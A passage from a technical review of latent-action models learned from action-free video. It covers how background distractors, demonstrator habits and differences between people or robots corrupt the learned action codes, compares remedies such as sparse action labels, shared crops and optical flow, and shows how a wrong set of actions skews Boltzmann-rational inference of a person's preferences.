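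The prediction's squared error against the real next frame was roughly five times that of the model's ordinary prediction, a difference of 7.3 decibels (dB). Against the altered next frame, the prediction was only 1.9 dB worse than the one the model makes when both frames come from the altered recording. Unfamiliar images could explain much of that gap, since the model's ordinary predictions are 1.4 dB worse on altered recordings than on original ones.

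The swap changes only the robot's appearance, and real robots don't change make between frames. The test is strong evidence that LAPA's codes contain part of the next frame, but only indirect evidence about background changes such as people walking past. A smaller experiment in the paper tests such changes directly, using a nonlinear network with five codes. A square moves around the top three rows of a four-by-four grid while the pixels in the bottom row flash at random. As the flashes got brighter, the model predicted the bottom row more accurately, and its codes for the same movement became less consistent.

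### How much distractors hurt a trained model

Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, measured the harm from such changes in a simulator. They recorded expert programs controlling four bodies: a cheetah, a two-legged walker, a one-legged hopper and a humanoid. Each dataset had 5,000 runs of 1,000 steps. One version of the data had plain backgrounds. In the other, one of 60 real videos played behind the body, the camera shook and the body changed colour. They made these distractors as strong as they could while a policy trained on all the true actions still performed about as well as the expert. They reported every score as a fraction of that policy's score, so a low score reflects poor latent-action codes more than the added difficulty of the images.

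LAPO worked well on videos with plain backgrounds once Nikulin and colleagues stopped rounding its codes. When the videos contained distractors, it did badly with or without rounding, and simply imitating the few labelled runs worked better. They suspect that a tight bottleneck can make the results worse, because a background video may explain the change in the picture more easily than the action does.

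LAOM changes LAPO in four ways. It infers the code from frames up to ten steps apart, uses 8,192 numbers per code instead of 128, predicts learned features instead of pixels, and randomly distorts the training images. Together these changes cut the linear probe's error by a factor of eight, bringing it close to the error with plain backgrounds. By this measure, distractors had made LAPO's codes about eight times worse. But the control score only doubled, and was barely better than that of imitating the labelled runs.

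The size of the code probably explains the difference. A code of 8,192 numbers can hold most of what changes in the picture, and a probe can recover the true action from it. But the latent action policy also has to predict everything else in the code. When Nikulin and colleagues shrank LAOM's codes to 64 numbers, its performance fell by 63%.

### A small share of labelled actions

Nikulin and colleagues also used the decoder's labelled runs earlier, while training the latent-action model. They added a loss for predicting the true action from the code with a linear formula. With labels for 2.5% of the data, the average score rose to 0.44, about a fourfold improvement. Shrinking the codes to 64 numbers now reduced performance by only 16%.

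In the linear model, a code that mixes in the courier's movement predicts the woman's action less accurately, so the extra loss pushes the inverse model towards directions that exogenous changes don't affect. Zhang and colleagues prove that this removes the exogenous change completely in an artificial limit where the labels outweigh everything else, if the action and the exogenous changes affect the frame along perpendicular directions. With camera shake, the directions aren't perpendicular, because the shake also moves the woman's image. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, labels for 1% of the data were enough to restore good codes even when a second agent moved strongly.

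*Why Latent Actions Fail* also tested action labels on real robot video. It retrained LAPA's latent-action model with one remedy at a time and used a linear probe to predict the arm's movement from the codes. Always guessing the average movement would give an error of 1. The probe's error was 0.42 with no remedy and 0.12 with action labels, the lowest of any remedy compared.

The action labels, however, have to come from the agent in the video. Nikulin and colleagues trained on video of three of their four simulated bodies and took labels only from the fourth. The labels still improved the latent-action model, but the final policy was no better than one trained from scratch on the labels alone. Web video of people has much the same problem, because the available labels come from robots. For first-person video, Nikulin and colleagues suggest hand tracking as a substitute for these labels.

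### Shared random crops

During training, the inverse model in IGOR, another latent-action model for robots, receives both frames cropped at the same randomly chosen position. The forward model receives the current frame with a different crop and predicts the next frame with that second crop.

Zhang and colleagues analyse a linear version of this. Without crops, the code can contain any amount of information about the current frame, because the forward model can subtract it again through $A$. Now add a random vector $\kappa_1$ to both frames for the inverse model and another, $\kappa_2$, to both frames for the forward model. The loss gains two terms,

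$$\mathbb E\lVert B(C+D)\kappa_1\rVert^2+\mathbb E\lVert (I-A)\kappa_2\rVert^2,$$

and the best solution has $A=I$ and $C=-D$. The code is then $D(o'-o)=D(q+\varepsilon)$, so it describes only the change between the frames, and "nothing moved" has the same code in every scene.

Cropping takes little compute, needs no labels, and stops the codes from describing the current scene. But it does not remove exogenous movement, so the courier is still in $\varepsilon$ and training still amounts to principal component analysis on $q+\varepsilon$.

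The two frames of a pair must share a crop, because shifting only one would imitate a camera movement. *World Action Learning via Interaction-Centric Spectral Latent Guidance* (2026) uses this fact to test trained models. It compares how much the code changes when both frames are distorted in the same way and when each is distorted differently. The difference mostly measures how sensitive the code is to camera motion.

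### Features that react less to the background

The average size of the exogenous change depends on how often the background changes and on how much the representation of the frame changes when it does. Researchers can't control how often people walk past a camera, but they can choose a less sensitive representation. *Why Latent Actions Fail* replaced pixels with features from DINOv2, a pretrained image model whose features often follow objects. On the robot recordings, this reduced the probe's error from 0.42 to 0.32. It also reduced the leak. In the swap test, the model without remedies made a prediction 0.7 dB closer to the altered frame than to the real one, whereas with DINOv2 features the prediction was 3.4 dB closer to the real one.

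*Olaf-World* gives latent-action codes a common reference by aligning them with changes in the features of the video encoder V-JEPA 2. How well this works depends on how much of the picture the background fills. When Xie and colleagues added the reference to LAOM, a latent-action model, the action error for the hopper in the distractor tasks rose from 2.70 to 3.16. In that task, the background video fills most of the frame, and the changes in V-JEPA 2's features contained no linear information about the action. The feature changes did contain such information in real robot recordings, where the arm causes much more of the change in the picture. Adding the reference to UniVLA, another latent-action model, cut the error of its unrounded codes from 0.59 to 0.35 on one dataset.

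### Optical flow

Optical flow leaves out anything that stands still, and software can estimate it without human labels. In *LAOF*, Bu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained an extra network to reconstruct the flow from the latent action alone, which pushes the latent action to encode movement.

Using flow without action labels raised the average success rate on the LIBERO tabletop tasks by 4.2 percentage points over LAPO. Using labels for 1% of the actions, without flow, raised it by 8.7 points, and using both raised it by 11.5. Bu and colleagues conclude that flow without labels matches or beats methods that use 1% of the labels. This holds for the average error of the predicted actions on LIBERO, but not for the average success rate.

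LIBERO's backgrounds don't move, so we can learn little from those results about couriers, who produce optical flow like anyone else. For scenes where other things move, Bu and colleagues name the agent in a text prompt, use a segmentation program to outline it, and erase the flow everywhere else. Xie and colleagues also erased the flow outside the body when they added their optical-flow target to LAOM, but the background's share of the codes' response did not fall. This is probably because the model still had to predict the features of the whole next frame, and encoding the background helped it do so.

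### Language

UniVLA uses task descriptions to steer its codes towards changes relevant to the task. A description such as "put the cup in the sink" can steer them towards the arm and the cup rather than a person in the background. The benefit seems limited so far. Xie and colleagues fitted linear probes to the published UniVLA's rounded codes on six sets of robot recordings and found errors ranging from 0.46 to 0.83, although UniVLA may have been trained on some of the same recordings.

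A language description is already somebody's interpretation of what the demonstrator was trying to do, so codes that depend on it are not independent evidence about the goal.

### Several camera views

Suppose that two recordings show the same event under different exogenous conditions, with frames $o,o'$ in one and $\tilde o,\tilde o'$ in the other. A model can infer the code from one recording and use it to predict the other:

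$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\big\lVert o'-f_{\text{fwd}}(o,\tilde z)\big\rVert^2,\qquad \tilde z=f_{\text{inv}}(\tilde o,\tilde o').$$

*MVP-LAM* does this with cameras in different positions. In the linear model, if each recording is first rescaled so that its changes vary equally in every direction, the loss leads to *canonical correlation analysis*, which finds the changes that correlate most strongly between two sets of data. Principal component analysis instead finds the largest changes in one set. If two cameras shake independently, describing one camera's shake doesn't help predict the other's picture, so the best code leaves it out.

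*Why Latent Actions Fail* tried the method on robot recordings, using the copies with a different robot as the second "view". The probe's error fell from 0.42 to 0.36, less than it fell with labels or DINOv2 features. In a separate test with a simulated cheetah whose colours and viewpoint drifted, the method raised the normalised score from 0.05 to 0.16, similar to the scores with action labels (0.15) and optical flow (0.18).

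The method needs matched recordings of the same event, which web video rarely provides. It also removes only the exogenous changes that differ between the recordings. For example, two cameras in the lobby would both record the courier, so a code that includes the courier's steps would help predict either view.

### The agent-centred models of autumn 2026

Two recent models try to pick out the agent's movement without labels or masks.

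Xie and colleagues compress each frame into a short list of numbers, the *agent state*, and both the inverse and the forward model use only this state. A state that recorded only the wallpaper would be very easy to predict, so they add a second task, in which the model has to identify which of several neighbouring frames a state came from by comparing it with DINOv2 features from every part of each frame. The wallpaper and the robot's paint match every frame equally well, wherever they appear in the picture, so only details that change between frames help, such as the position of a limb. Removing this task raised the hopper's action error from 1.14 to 3.32.

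The table compares this model with other remedies on the distractor tasks. MaskLAM outlines the agent with a segmentation program and predicts only the pixels inside the outline. The score is each method's performance when its decoder is trained on 32 labelled runs, as a fraction of the performance of a policy trained on fully labelled data. The last column shows the background's share of the codes' response in Xie and colleagues' freezing test, averaged over all four tasks.

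| Method | Action error, hopper | Score, hopper | Background's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | 16.55 | 0.07 | 76% |
| LAOM | 2.70 | 0.11 | 40% |
| LAOM with optical flow | 2.35 | 0.15 | 44% |
| MaskLAM | 2.41 | 0.15 | 19% |
| LAOM with 0.6% of actions labelled | 1.04 | 0.27 | 27% |
| LAOM with 2.6% of actions labelled | 0.78 | 0.36 | 25% |
| Agent-state model | 1.14 | 0.37 | 9% |

Training with action labels still gives the lowest action error, but even with 2.6% of the actions labelled, a quarter of the codes' response comes from the background. The agent-state model responds much less to the background and controls the hopper just as well. It still had a lower error than LAOM (1.50 versus 3.40) when the background videos played 16 times faster.

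On the six sets of robot recordings, adding the agent state to UniVLA reduced the errors of its rounded codes to between 0.28 and 0.69. Training with the true actions gave errors between 0.14 and 0.49. Wrist rotation and gripper commands remain hard to recover. This seriously limits goal inference, because the moment when a hand closes on an object often reveals the person's goal.

The method relies on the agent being the most distinctive thing that changes from moment to moment. This suits a video of a single body with a film playing behind it. In the lobby, the courier's limbs also move from frame to frame, and nothing in the training makes the model favor the woman's movements over the courier's.

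Fu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Is Not Acting*, start from the mismatch Schmidt and Jiang saw between good prediction and good latent actions. In their model, ACT-LAM, a small set of learned queries selects which changes in the picture go into the code. The forward model then updates its representation of the code at every layer, which makes the code harder to ignore. When used to plan six simulated robot tasks, ACT-LAM had a combined success rate that was 49% of the rate with a perfect simulator, compared with 41% for DiLA, the best earlier model.

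This design lowers the quality of ACT-LAM's predicted images. After 15 predicted steps on one set of robot recordings, its average error was 0.71, compared with 0.32 for DiLA, which had extra training for long predictions. It is unclear how much the design helps with changes the demonstrator did not cause. Fu and colleagues' main experiments add no moving distractors, and the queries settle on the parts of the picture with the most noticeable motion, which in the lobby could be the courier.

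### Deciding who the agent is

*Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity* (Nam, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) argues that video alone gives no principled basis for deciding which changes are the demonstrator's action. The action and outside influences together change the physical scene, which then changes the picture, and neither step can generally be reversed. If a cup slides across a table, for example, someone may have pushed it or the table may have tilted. The paper's model therefore describes all the movement in the scene as combinations of small local changes, and uses a few labelled runs to determine which of them the agent controls.

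What counts as exogenous also depends on the purpose. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *One Prior, Two Dynamics*, trained one version of their model for navigation, where the camera's movement is the action. The fixed camera's tremble in the lobby is noise, but if the woman wore the camera on her head, its movement would show where she looked, which is good evidence of what interested her.

Several of the remedies work because a person has already decided which changes in the video count as the agent's actions. Action labels identify the agent as the one whose controls someone recorded. A text prompt or a mask specifies the agent directly, and a task description does so indirectly. Even discarding shaky clips, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, presupposes that camera movement isn't the action of interest. Making a paired recording also involves a choice, because the model learns to ignore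 whatever differs between the two versions.

Random crops, pretrained features and the two agent-centred models work without anyone identifying the agent in the video. They rely instead on general assumptions, such as that the agent is a foreground object or the thing that moves most distinctively. Those assumptions suit a video of one robot arm much better than one of a busy lobby.

We can easily specify whose goals we want to infer from a video. This settles whose movements count, but not which other changes that person caused. Suppose a woman presses a lift button and the doors open. A mask that keeps only her body removes the doors along with unrelated people, such as a courier. Without the mask, the model has to infer from video alone that she opened these doors and that somebody else opened the pair next to them.

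## When the demonstrator's habits hide the actions

Even if the lobby video had no courier, other lift or camera shake, so that the woman caused every change in it, her actions could still be missing from the latent codes. A forward model needs a code only for what it can't predict from the current frame, and if she always does the same thing in the same situation, it can predict what she will do from that frame alone.

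### A forward model that ignores its code

Lachapelle describes the extreme case. Suppose the demonstrator's policy is deterministic, so that she takes the action $a=\pi(o)$ every time she sees frame $o$. If $g$ is the true rule that turns a frame and an action into the next frame, the next frame is always $g(o,\pi(o))$. The forward model can learn this combined function directly:

$$\hat g(o,z)=g(o,\pi(o))\qquad\text{for every code } z.$$

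Its predictions are perfect, and the inverse model can output the same code for every transition. All her actions then share one code.

In the sprite game, a player might always move right until the last square and then stay there. A world model trained on this player's videos can learn that pattern as part of the game's physics rather than as the player's choice. The forward model then ignores the code, so changing the code has no effect, and the model can't show what pressing left would have done.

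Lachapelle's general theorem, which guarantees one code per action under four assumptions, covers some deterministic demonstrators. Suppose the woman steps left whenever she is left of a pillar and right whenever she is right of it. The two sets of situations meet at the pillar, and the exact definition of support includes that boundary in both, so the supports overlap as the theorem requires. Without a code, the forward model's prediction would have to jump at the pillar, which the theorem rules out by allowing only continuous forward models. But a real network can change its prediction very steeply there and get almost the same loss without using a code, so the theorem offers little protection in practice.

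Most people are slightly inconsistent, so their actions vary enough to give the code some information to encode, but perhaps not much. Suppose the player goes right 95% of the time and left 5% of the time, and each square of the picture is scored 1 if lit and 0 if not. Without a code, the average squared error is 0.095 per step, compared with 0.5 for a player who goes each way equally often. A lamp that fills one square and is on at random half the time adds 0.25. If only two codes are available, training therefore uses them for the lamp, and the model predicts an average of the player's left and right moves.

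### The random part of the policy

Zhang and colleagues reach a similar result in their linear model, where the code is $z=Co+Do'$ and the predicted frame is $Ao+Bz$. Their principal-component result assumed that the changes in the video were unrelated to the current frame. They then let the action depend on the frame:

$$a=\Pi_d\,o+\pi_s.$$

The first term is the demonstrator's habit, which the frame predicts, and $\pi_s$ is the random part of her behaviour. As before, the matrix $X$ turns her action into a visible change, and $\varepsilon$ is the exogenous change. The prediction error becomes

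$$o'-\hat o'=\big[(I-BD)(I+X\Pi_d)-A-BC\big]\,o+(I-BD)(X\pi_s+\varepsilon).$$

The forward model can choose $A$ to make the square bracket zero. If the frame, the random part and the exogenous change are uncorrelated, this is also the best choice, and the remaining loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\big\lVert(I-BD)(X\pi_s+\varepsilon)\big\rVert^2.$$

The habit $\Pi_d$ no longer appears because the matrix $A$, which was supposed to describe how the world behaves, has absorbed it. Only the random part of the policy and the exogenous change determine which directions the code records.

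In the earlier lobby example, the woman's steps had a variance of 1 and the courier's had a variance of 0.25, so a code with one number described the woman. If she is heading for the stairs and her position predicts 90% of the variance in her steps, only 0.1 is left for the code to explain. The best code then describes the courier, even though her steps still vary more than his.

In simulations, Zhang and colleagues gradually replaced random behaviour with behaviour determined by the frame, and the code contained less and less information about the action. They recommend using data from more random policies where possible, and warn that recordings of experts may not be enough. This matters for robotics, where many datasets come from people steering a robot while watching what it does.

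Expert recordings can be useful, since LAPO learned its Procgen codes from them alone. But its experts were trained with PPO, which normally produces policies that choose actions partly at random, and that randomness may have helped.

### Consistent people and strong preferences

A demonstrator who is useful for inferring goals can be a poor one for discovering actions, and vice versa. If we assume that people act optimally, goals are easier to infer from someone who chooses consistently, because each choice shows that the chosen option was at least as good as every alternative. But a latent-action model trained on video of the same person may never learn that other actions were possible.

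Boltzmann rationality makes the trade-off gradual. In the earlier example, the stairs were better by 2.2 minutes, and the woman took the lift one morning in ten. If they were better by 5 minutes, she would take it about one morning in 149. The stronger her preference, the less footage there is of the option she rejects, and we need that footage to measure the preference. At the other extreme, with $\beta=0$, she chooses at random, so the video shows both options equally often but gives no evidence of which she prefers.

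The demonstrator can have a consistent reason for a choice that the forward model can't predict. Suppose she takes the lift exactly when her knee hurts. The camera can't see her knee, so her choices look random and the model needs a code to distinguish them. This helps us discover her actions, but it misleads us about her goals. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality would read her mixed choices as a weak preference for one route, when she has a strong preference that changes with her knee.

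Footage of many people also adds variety. If one person always takes the stairs and another always takes the lift, the pooled videos contain both. Whether this helps depends on what information the model has about who is in each video.

### One television, several viewers

Footage of a single viewer can't settle whether the television in Schur's example is faulty or controlled by a remote. Footage of several viewers can, if we know who is watching in each clip and their habits differ enough. If the channel changes equally often for everyone, the natural explanation is the television. If it changes more often for some viewers, the difference must come from what they do, provided that a viewer's identity affects the channel in no other way. The earlier mixture equation now has a separate policy for each viewer $e$:

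$$p(o'\mid o,e)=\sum_a p(o'\mid o,a)\,\pi_e(a\mid o).$$

We can estimate the left-hand side by counting. On the right, the effects of the actions, $p(o'\mid o,a)$, are the same for everyone, and only the policy $\pi_e$ depends on the viewer. The problem is to split the observed probabilities into shared effects and individual habits.

Schur looks for the split in which the actions' effects are most alike. It puts each action's outcome probabilities in a column of a matrix $T$ and minimises $\det(T^\top T)$, the squared volume that the columns span. Schur calls this rule conservative because it attributes to the actions only the influence needed to explain the differences between viewers.

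### Two viewers who are not consistent enough

Suppose there are really two actions. Doing nothing never changes the channel, and pressing the remote always does. The first viewer presses it 20% of the time and the second 70% of the time, so we observe switching rates of 0.2 and 0.7.

Let $t_1$ and $t_2$ be the probabilities that the two actions change the channel, with $t_1<t_2$. Each viewer's switching rate is a weighted average of these two numbers, so it must lie between them. Any $t_1$ up to 0.2 therefore fits the footage, together with any $t_2$ from 0.7 upwards. With only two outcomes, the squared volume is

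$$\det(T^\top T)=(t_2-t_1)^2.$$

The table shows three of the explanations that fit perfectly.

| Explanation | $t_1$ | $t_2$ | First viewer takes action 2 | Second viewer takes action 2 | Squared volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0 | 1 | 20% | 70% | 1 |
| A slightly unreliable remote | 0.1 | 0.9 | 12.5% | 75% | 0.64 |
| Smallest volume | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0% | 100% | 0.25 |

Schur's criterion selects the last row, in which each viewer always takes the same imaginary action. The true explanation has the largest volume of any that fit, so the criterion ranks it last. More footage of these two viewers would only add support for the wrong explanation.

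Geometrically, the criterion selects the smallest shape with a given number of corners that contains all the data points, as *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) explains. Here the shape is a line segment whose ends are the two viewers. *Maximum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2026) points out that minimising the volume of one factor is equivalent to maximising the volume of the other when the fit is exact. For the television, making the effects of the actions as similar as possible therefore also makes the viewers' estimated habits as different as possible, so the criterion represents two people with moderate habits as two people who never vary.

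Adding a viewer with a rate of 0.4 would change nothing, because 0.4 already lies inside the segment. Adding one viewer who never pressed the remote and one who always did would move the ends to 0 and 1, and the criterion would then give the right answer. Schur's method can therefore handle people with consistent habits, as long as those habits differ from person to person.

### How varied the demonstrators must be

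The general condition is that the demonstrators' policies are *sufficiently scattered*. An older and stricter condition, *separability*, requires that each action have some demonstrator who always takes it. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) describes sufficient scattering as much more relaxed, but the two conditions are the same when there are only two actions.

The difference appears with three actions. Each demonstrator's policy can then be shown as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for the actions. A demonstrator who always takes the first action is at the first corner, and one who takes all three equally often is in the middle. The outline around the points must contain the largest circle that fits inside the triangle, and may touch that circle only where the circle touches the triangle's sides.

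The condition can hold without anyone at a corner of the triangle. Six people would be enough if each avoided one action and split their choices 70–30 between the other two, with every combination represented. With a 60–40 split, the outline would cut into the circle and the condition would fail. Because the circle touches all three sides, for each action there must also be people who never take it. This has to hold in each situation, so the exact guarantee fails if everyone has even a small chance of taking every action.

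Schur also assumes that we know how many actions there are and have at least that many demonstrators. The actions' effects must be *linearly independent*, meaning that we can't reproduce one action's outcome probabilities by combining those of the others. For example, pressing the remote so lightly that it works half the time has the same effect as tossing a coin to decide whether to press it properly, so the method can't recover the light press as a third action alongside pressing properly and not pressing.

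When these conditions hold, the criterion recovers every demonstrator's policy and the effect of every action, everything except the actions' names. The names could still differ from one frame to the next, but Schur proves that one set of names works for every frame if the effects vary continuously and the possible frames form a single connected piece. A few labelled actions are then enough to fix the names. If the frames fall into separate pieces, each piece needs its own labelled actions.

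This result assumes exact probabilities, but real footage provides only estimates. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* proves that the criterion still works with some noise if a stronger form of scattering holds. For neural networks, Schur proposes training a forward model together with a policy for each demonstrator. One penalty applies to the volume of the effects, and another stops the policies from becoming too similar. Schur's paper is purely theoretical and doesn't test this method.

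The theorem also compares different people in the same frame $o$. This works for the television, because the viewers are off camera. In the lobby, the woman is in the picture, so a different person means a different frame. Because the frame shows who is there, a forward model could predict the stairs for one person and the lift for another without using a code. To apply the method, we would need a description of the scene that leaves out who the person is but keeps where they are and what they can do.

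### When identity changes the outcome too

The method's central assumption is that identity affects the outcome only through the person's actions. Suppose both television viewers press the remote 70% of the time, but the first viewer's batteries are nearly flat and only two presses in seven work. The switching rates are again 0.2 and 0.7, so Schur's method gives the same answer as before, that the viewers have opposite habits, although their habits are identical.

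The same choice can have different results for different people because their bodies, tools and surroundings differ. A movement that gets a tall person's hand to a shelf leaves a short person's hand below it, and a push that cuts with a sharp knife makes a blunt one slip. One office may also have a faster lift than another. A model that attributes every difference in results to habit will infer differences in people's choices that don't exist.

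Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SCAR*, address this problem in robots, where the same command can have different effects because of a robot's shape, controller, delays and contact with objects. They try to learn latent actions that mean the same thing for every robot. Like CLAW, *SCAR* trains its inverse model with a reversed gradient, but it uses the gradient to remove information about which robot is acting.

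*SCAR*'s theorem assumes that the shared action is statistically independent of which robot performs it. The same action can have different effects on different robots, but the actions must be distributed in the same way for every robot. This is almost the opposite of Schur's assumption, which allows people's choices to differ but requires the same choice to have the same effect for everyone. In the television example, *SCAR*'s assumption would correspond to two viewers with the same habits and different remotes. The assumption is fairly natural for *SCAR*'s robot experiments, because all four robots perform the same task. It is much less natural for people, whose different choices are often what we want to explain.

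The benefit was also modest. When Liu and colleagues applied codes from three of the robots to pictures of the fourth, a separate classifier gave the robot that the code came from an average probability of 7.4% in the generated frames, compared with 10.2% without the added training terms.

It can be hard to tell which kind of difference is present. In *Improving Cross-embodiment Transfer in Latent Action Models with Action-Similarity Supervision*, Alvarez, Caballero and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell two robots apart from their latent actions. It was right every time for every model they evaluated. But each robot had demonstrated different tasks, so the classifier could have been recognising either the robot or the task. Even when given only the recorded movements of the robots' grippers, described in the same way for both, it was right 77.9% of the time, compared with 50%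 for guessing. Alvarez and colleagues conclude that the test can't separate the two causes.

One response is to give the forward model the actor's identity as an input. *villa-X* (2025) does this for the part of its model that predicts the robot's own physical state, because different robots have different controllers and definitions of an action, and it reports better results. But if the input identifies a particular person, the model can again learn that person's habits as if they were physics. Separating habits from bodies requires information from outside the video, such as knowledge that two people used the same remote.

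### Using differences to find what is controllable

In *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets*, Levine, Stone and Zhang (2025) use differences between demonstrators to decide which parts of a scene anyone controls. They start from an earlier proof that this is generally impossible from action-free video if the background also changes in a patterned way over time. Their method, CRAFT, compares videos of two agents who behave differently in the same environment. Anything neither agent controls should change in the same way in both sets of videos.

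CRAFT trains a model on pairs of consecutive frames to estimate the odds that each pair came from the first agent rather than the second. With equal amounts of footage of the two television viewers, a change of channel has odds of 2 to 7, and no change has odds of 8 to 3. A lamp that flickers equally often for both viewers doesn't affect these odds. Pairs with the same change in the controllable part of the scene therefore cluster around the same odds, even when their backgrounds differ. The method starts from a shared first state, uses the clusters to find the states that can follow it, and continues from there. It trains further classifiers to check whether two routes lead to the same state.

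At every controllable state, the relative odds of reaching any two possible next states must differ between the agents by at least a factor of $e^\alpha$. The television viewers differ by a factor of about 9, which is ample, even though they fail Schur's condition. CRAFT needs far more data when the agents are more alike. In Levine and colleagues' guarantee, halving a small $\alpha$ multiplies the required amount of data by about 16.

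CRAFT can work with less varied viewers because it assumes that the controllable part of the scene responds deterministically to actions. Under that assumption, if the channel changes 20% of the time, the viewer chose to change it 20% of the time. This is correct in the example because the remote always works. With a faulty remote, the same assumption would lead us to count the remote's failures as the viewer's choices not to change the channel. An observer who knows how reliable remotes are can choose between the two methods, but the switching rates alone aren't enough.

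Levine and colleagues tested CRAFT in a toy environment with 128 binary features. One feature was the state the agent controlled, and the rest combined that state with background noise. Of the two agents, one set the state at random and the other kept it unchanged three times out of four.

| Videos per agent | CRAFT | Classifying single frames | Classifying pairs of frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.4% | 67.8% | 87.4% |
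| 1,000 | 97.7% | 68.7% | 86.1% |
| 5,000 | over 99.9% | 69.7% | 82.1% |

The figures show how accurately each method identified the controlled state. Single frames didn't work because, after a few steps, both agents spent half their time in each state and differed only in how often they switched. Choosing the features that best identified the agent from pairs of frames also failed, because one decoy feature was a copy of the true state, inverted throughout a random half of the videos, so it switched exactly when the true state did.

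This setting is still very different from a lobby. CRAFT assumes that every video starts in the same controllable state. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that two people may not act differently in every situation, though footage of more people could help. The surroundings must also match. If couriers are more common in one woman's building than in another's, comparing the videos can make the couriers look like something the women control.

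CRAFT also assumes that the agents don't react to the background. If the woman takes the lift whenever a courier blocks the stairs, the courier's movements help predict hers, and the method may include him in the state it learns. Levine and colleagues suggest that this could sometimes be useful, because a feature that experts respond to may matter to their reward. The woman's reaction to the courier is evidence of what she wants, even though he isn't part of her actions.

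## How a wrong set of actions changes the inferred preference

To infer what the woman in the lobby prefers, an observer compares how often she takes each option. If the observer has only latent actions, the options are whatever the codes distinguish. The effect of a mismatch is easiest to see in a single choice. If she is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta=1$, the difference in reward between two options is again the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies:

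$$R(x)-R(y)=\ln\frac{P(x)}{P(y)}.$$

Suppose she takes the stairs on 80% of mornings and the lift on 20%. The stairs are then better by $\ln 4\approx 1.39$. The percentages in the worked examples are hypothetical, and we assume the observer has enough footage to know every frequency exactly.

### Worked examples

Renaming the actions doesn't change the inferred preference, because the formula uses only their frequencies. If the stairs are code 7 and the lift is code 3, the observer learns that code 7 is better by 1.39 and can watch the clips to see what code 7 means. But if the two codes swap meanings in half of the scenes, an observer who pools the footage will see each code half the time and conclude that she is indifferent.

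Suppose the model splits the stairs into two codes, one for setting off on the left foot and one for the right, and each appears on 40% of mornings. The inferred reward difference between either code and the lift is then $\ln(0.4/0.2)=\ln 2\approx 0.69$, half the true difference. In general, splitting an option evenly into $k$ codes lowers its inferred reward by $\ln k$. With five codes for the stairs, each appears on 16% of mornings, and the observer concludes that she prefers the lift by 0.22.

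How much this matters depends on what the reward is for. Under one standard that Skalse and Abate use, two reward functions are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. The two-code split meets this standard because the stairs still come first, but the five-code split does not. Even the two-code split gives wrong predictions if somebody later uses the reward with a correct list of options. A difference of 0.69 between one staircase and one lift predicts that she will take the stairs on 67% of mornings, not 80%.

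Merging has the opposite effect and raises an option's inferred reward. Suppose there is also an escalator, and she takes the stairs on 60% of mornings, the lift on 20% and the escalator on 20%. The reward for the stairs is $\ln 3\approx 1.10$ higher than for the lift. If one code covers both the lift and the escalator, that code has a frequency of 40%, and the inferred difference falls to $\ln 1.5\approx 0.41$. The merged code gets the reward $\ln(e^{R_{\text{lift}}}+e^{R_{\text{escalator}}})$, which is higher than the reward of the lift or the escalator alone.

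A model can also give codes to events that nobody chose. For example, a man waits at a bus stop, and a bus arrives in 30% of the clips. If the observer treats "a bus arrives" and "no bus arrives" as the man's two actions, the difference is $\ln(0.3/0.7)\approx -0.85$, so he seems to prefer that no bus comes. If the bus company doubled the service, so that a bus arrived in 60% of the clips, the difference would be 0.41 and he would seem to prefer that a bus comes, because the inferred preference depends entirely on the timetable.

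Background events do less harm when they are independent of a real choice and the observer compares the right codes. If a courier crosses the lobby on 30% of mornings whatever the woman does, the 80–20 choice between stairs and lift produces four codes:

| | Courier | No courier |
|---|---|---|
| Stairs | 24% | 56% |
| Lift | 6% | 14% |

Two codes from the same column give the correct 1.39. Comparing "stairs, no courier" with "lift, courier" gives 2.23.

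Finally, the model can miss an action that was available. If someone always turns left at a junction, the model may learn only one code there, because the forward model can predict the turn without using the code. With only one option in the denominator, the Boltzmann probability is $e^{R}/e^{R}=1$ for every reward, so every reward fits equally well. But if the observer knew that turning right was possible, a hundred left turns in a row would show with 95% confidence that the reward for turning left was higher by at least about 3.5.

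### What more video and labels can repair

The table lists the errors, and whether anything in the training data or the loss would reveal them.

| Mismatch | True difference | Inferred difference | Does more video help? | Do a few labelled actions help? | Does prediction get worse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed | 1.39 | 1.39 | Not needed | They supply the names | No |
| Swapped between scenes | 1.39 | 0 | Only if it connects the scenes | Yes, if they cover both kinds of scene | No |
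| Split | 1.39 | 0.69 | No | Yes | No |
| Merged | 1.10 | 0.41 | No | Partly | Only if the merged actions look different |
| Background event | No choice | −0.85 | Only if it shows other people | Yes | No, it improves |
| Vanished | Large | Anything | Only if someone turns right | Only if someone turns right | No |

More footage of the same person in the same place rarely corrects these errors, because they are present even when the frequencies are exact. It only makes the observer more confident in the wrong estimate. Footage of different people can help in the bus example. If a bus arrives equally often whoever is waiting, the natural explanation is that nobody at the stop controls it, as in Schur's argument about the television.

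A few labelled actions easily fix a split of one action into two codes. Once the observer sees that both codes go with "takes the stairs", it can add their frequencies and recover the 80 to 20 ratio. Labels also show that the bus's arrival is not part of the man's action, since his recorded action is "wait" whether or not a bus arrives.

Merged actions are harder because, even after labels show that the code covers two actions, the observer has to estimate how often each occurs. Suppose that of ten labelled examples of the merged code, five are the lift and five are the escalator. The lift's true share of that code could plausibly be from 19% to 81%, which puts the advantage of the stairs over the lift between 0.6 and 2.1. Using the labels to train the latent-action model, as Nikulin and colleagues did, could separate the two actions, but only if they look different on video.

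Labels from the person who always turns left don't help recover the missing action, because every label is "left", which the observer could already see.

Merging distinct actions is the only mistake in the set of actions that can make prediction worse. Even then, an observer can't easily tell that merging is the cause, because predictions of ordinary video always have some error for other reasons.

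### Options that look alike

The Boltzmann formula handles near-duplicates poorly even when every code stands for an action the person could have taken. If the building has three similar staircases and one lift, the formula treats them as four separate options. Economists and psychologists call this the duplicates problem.

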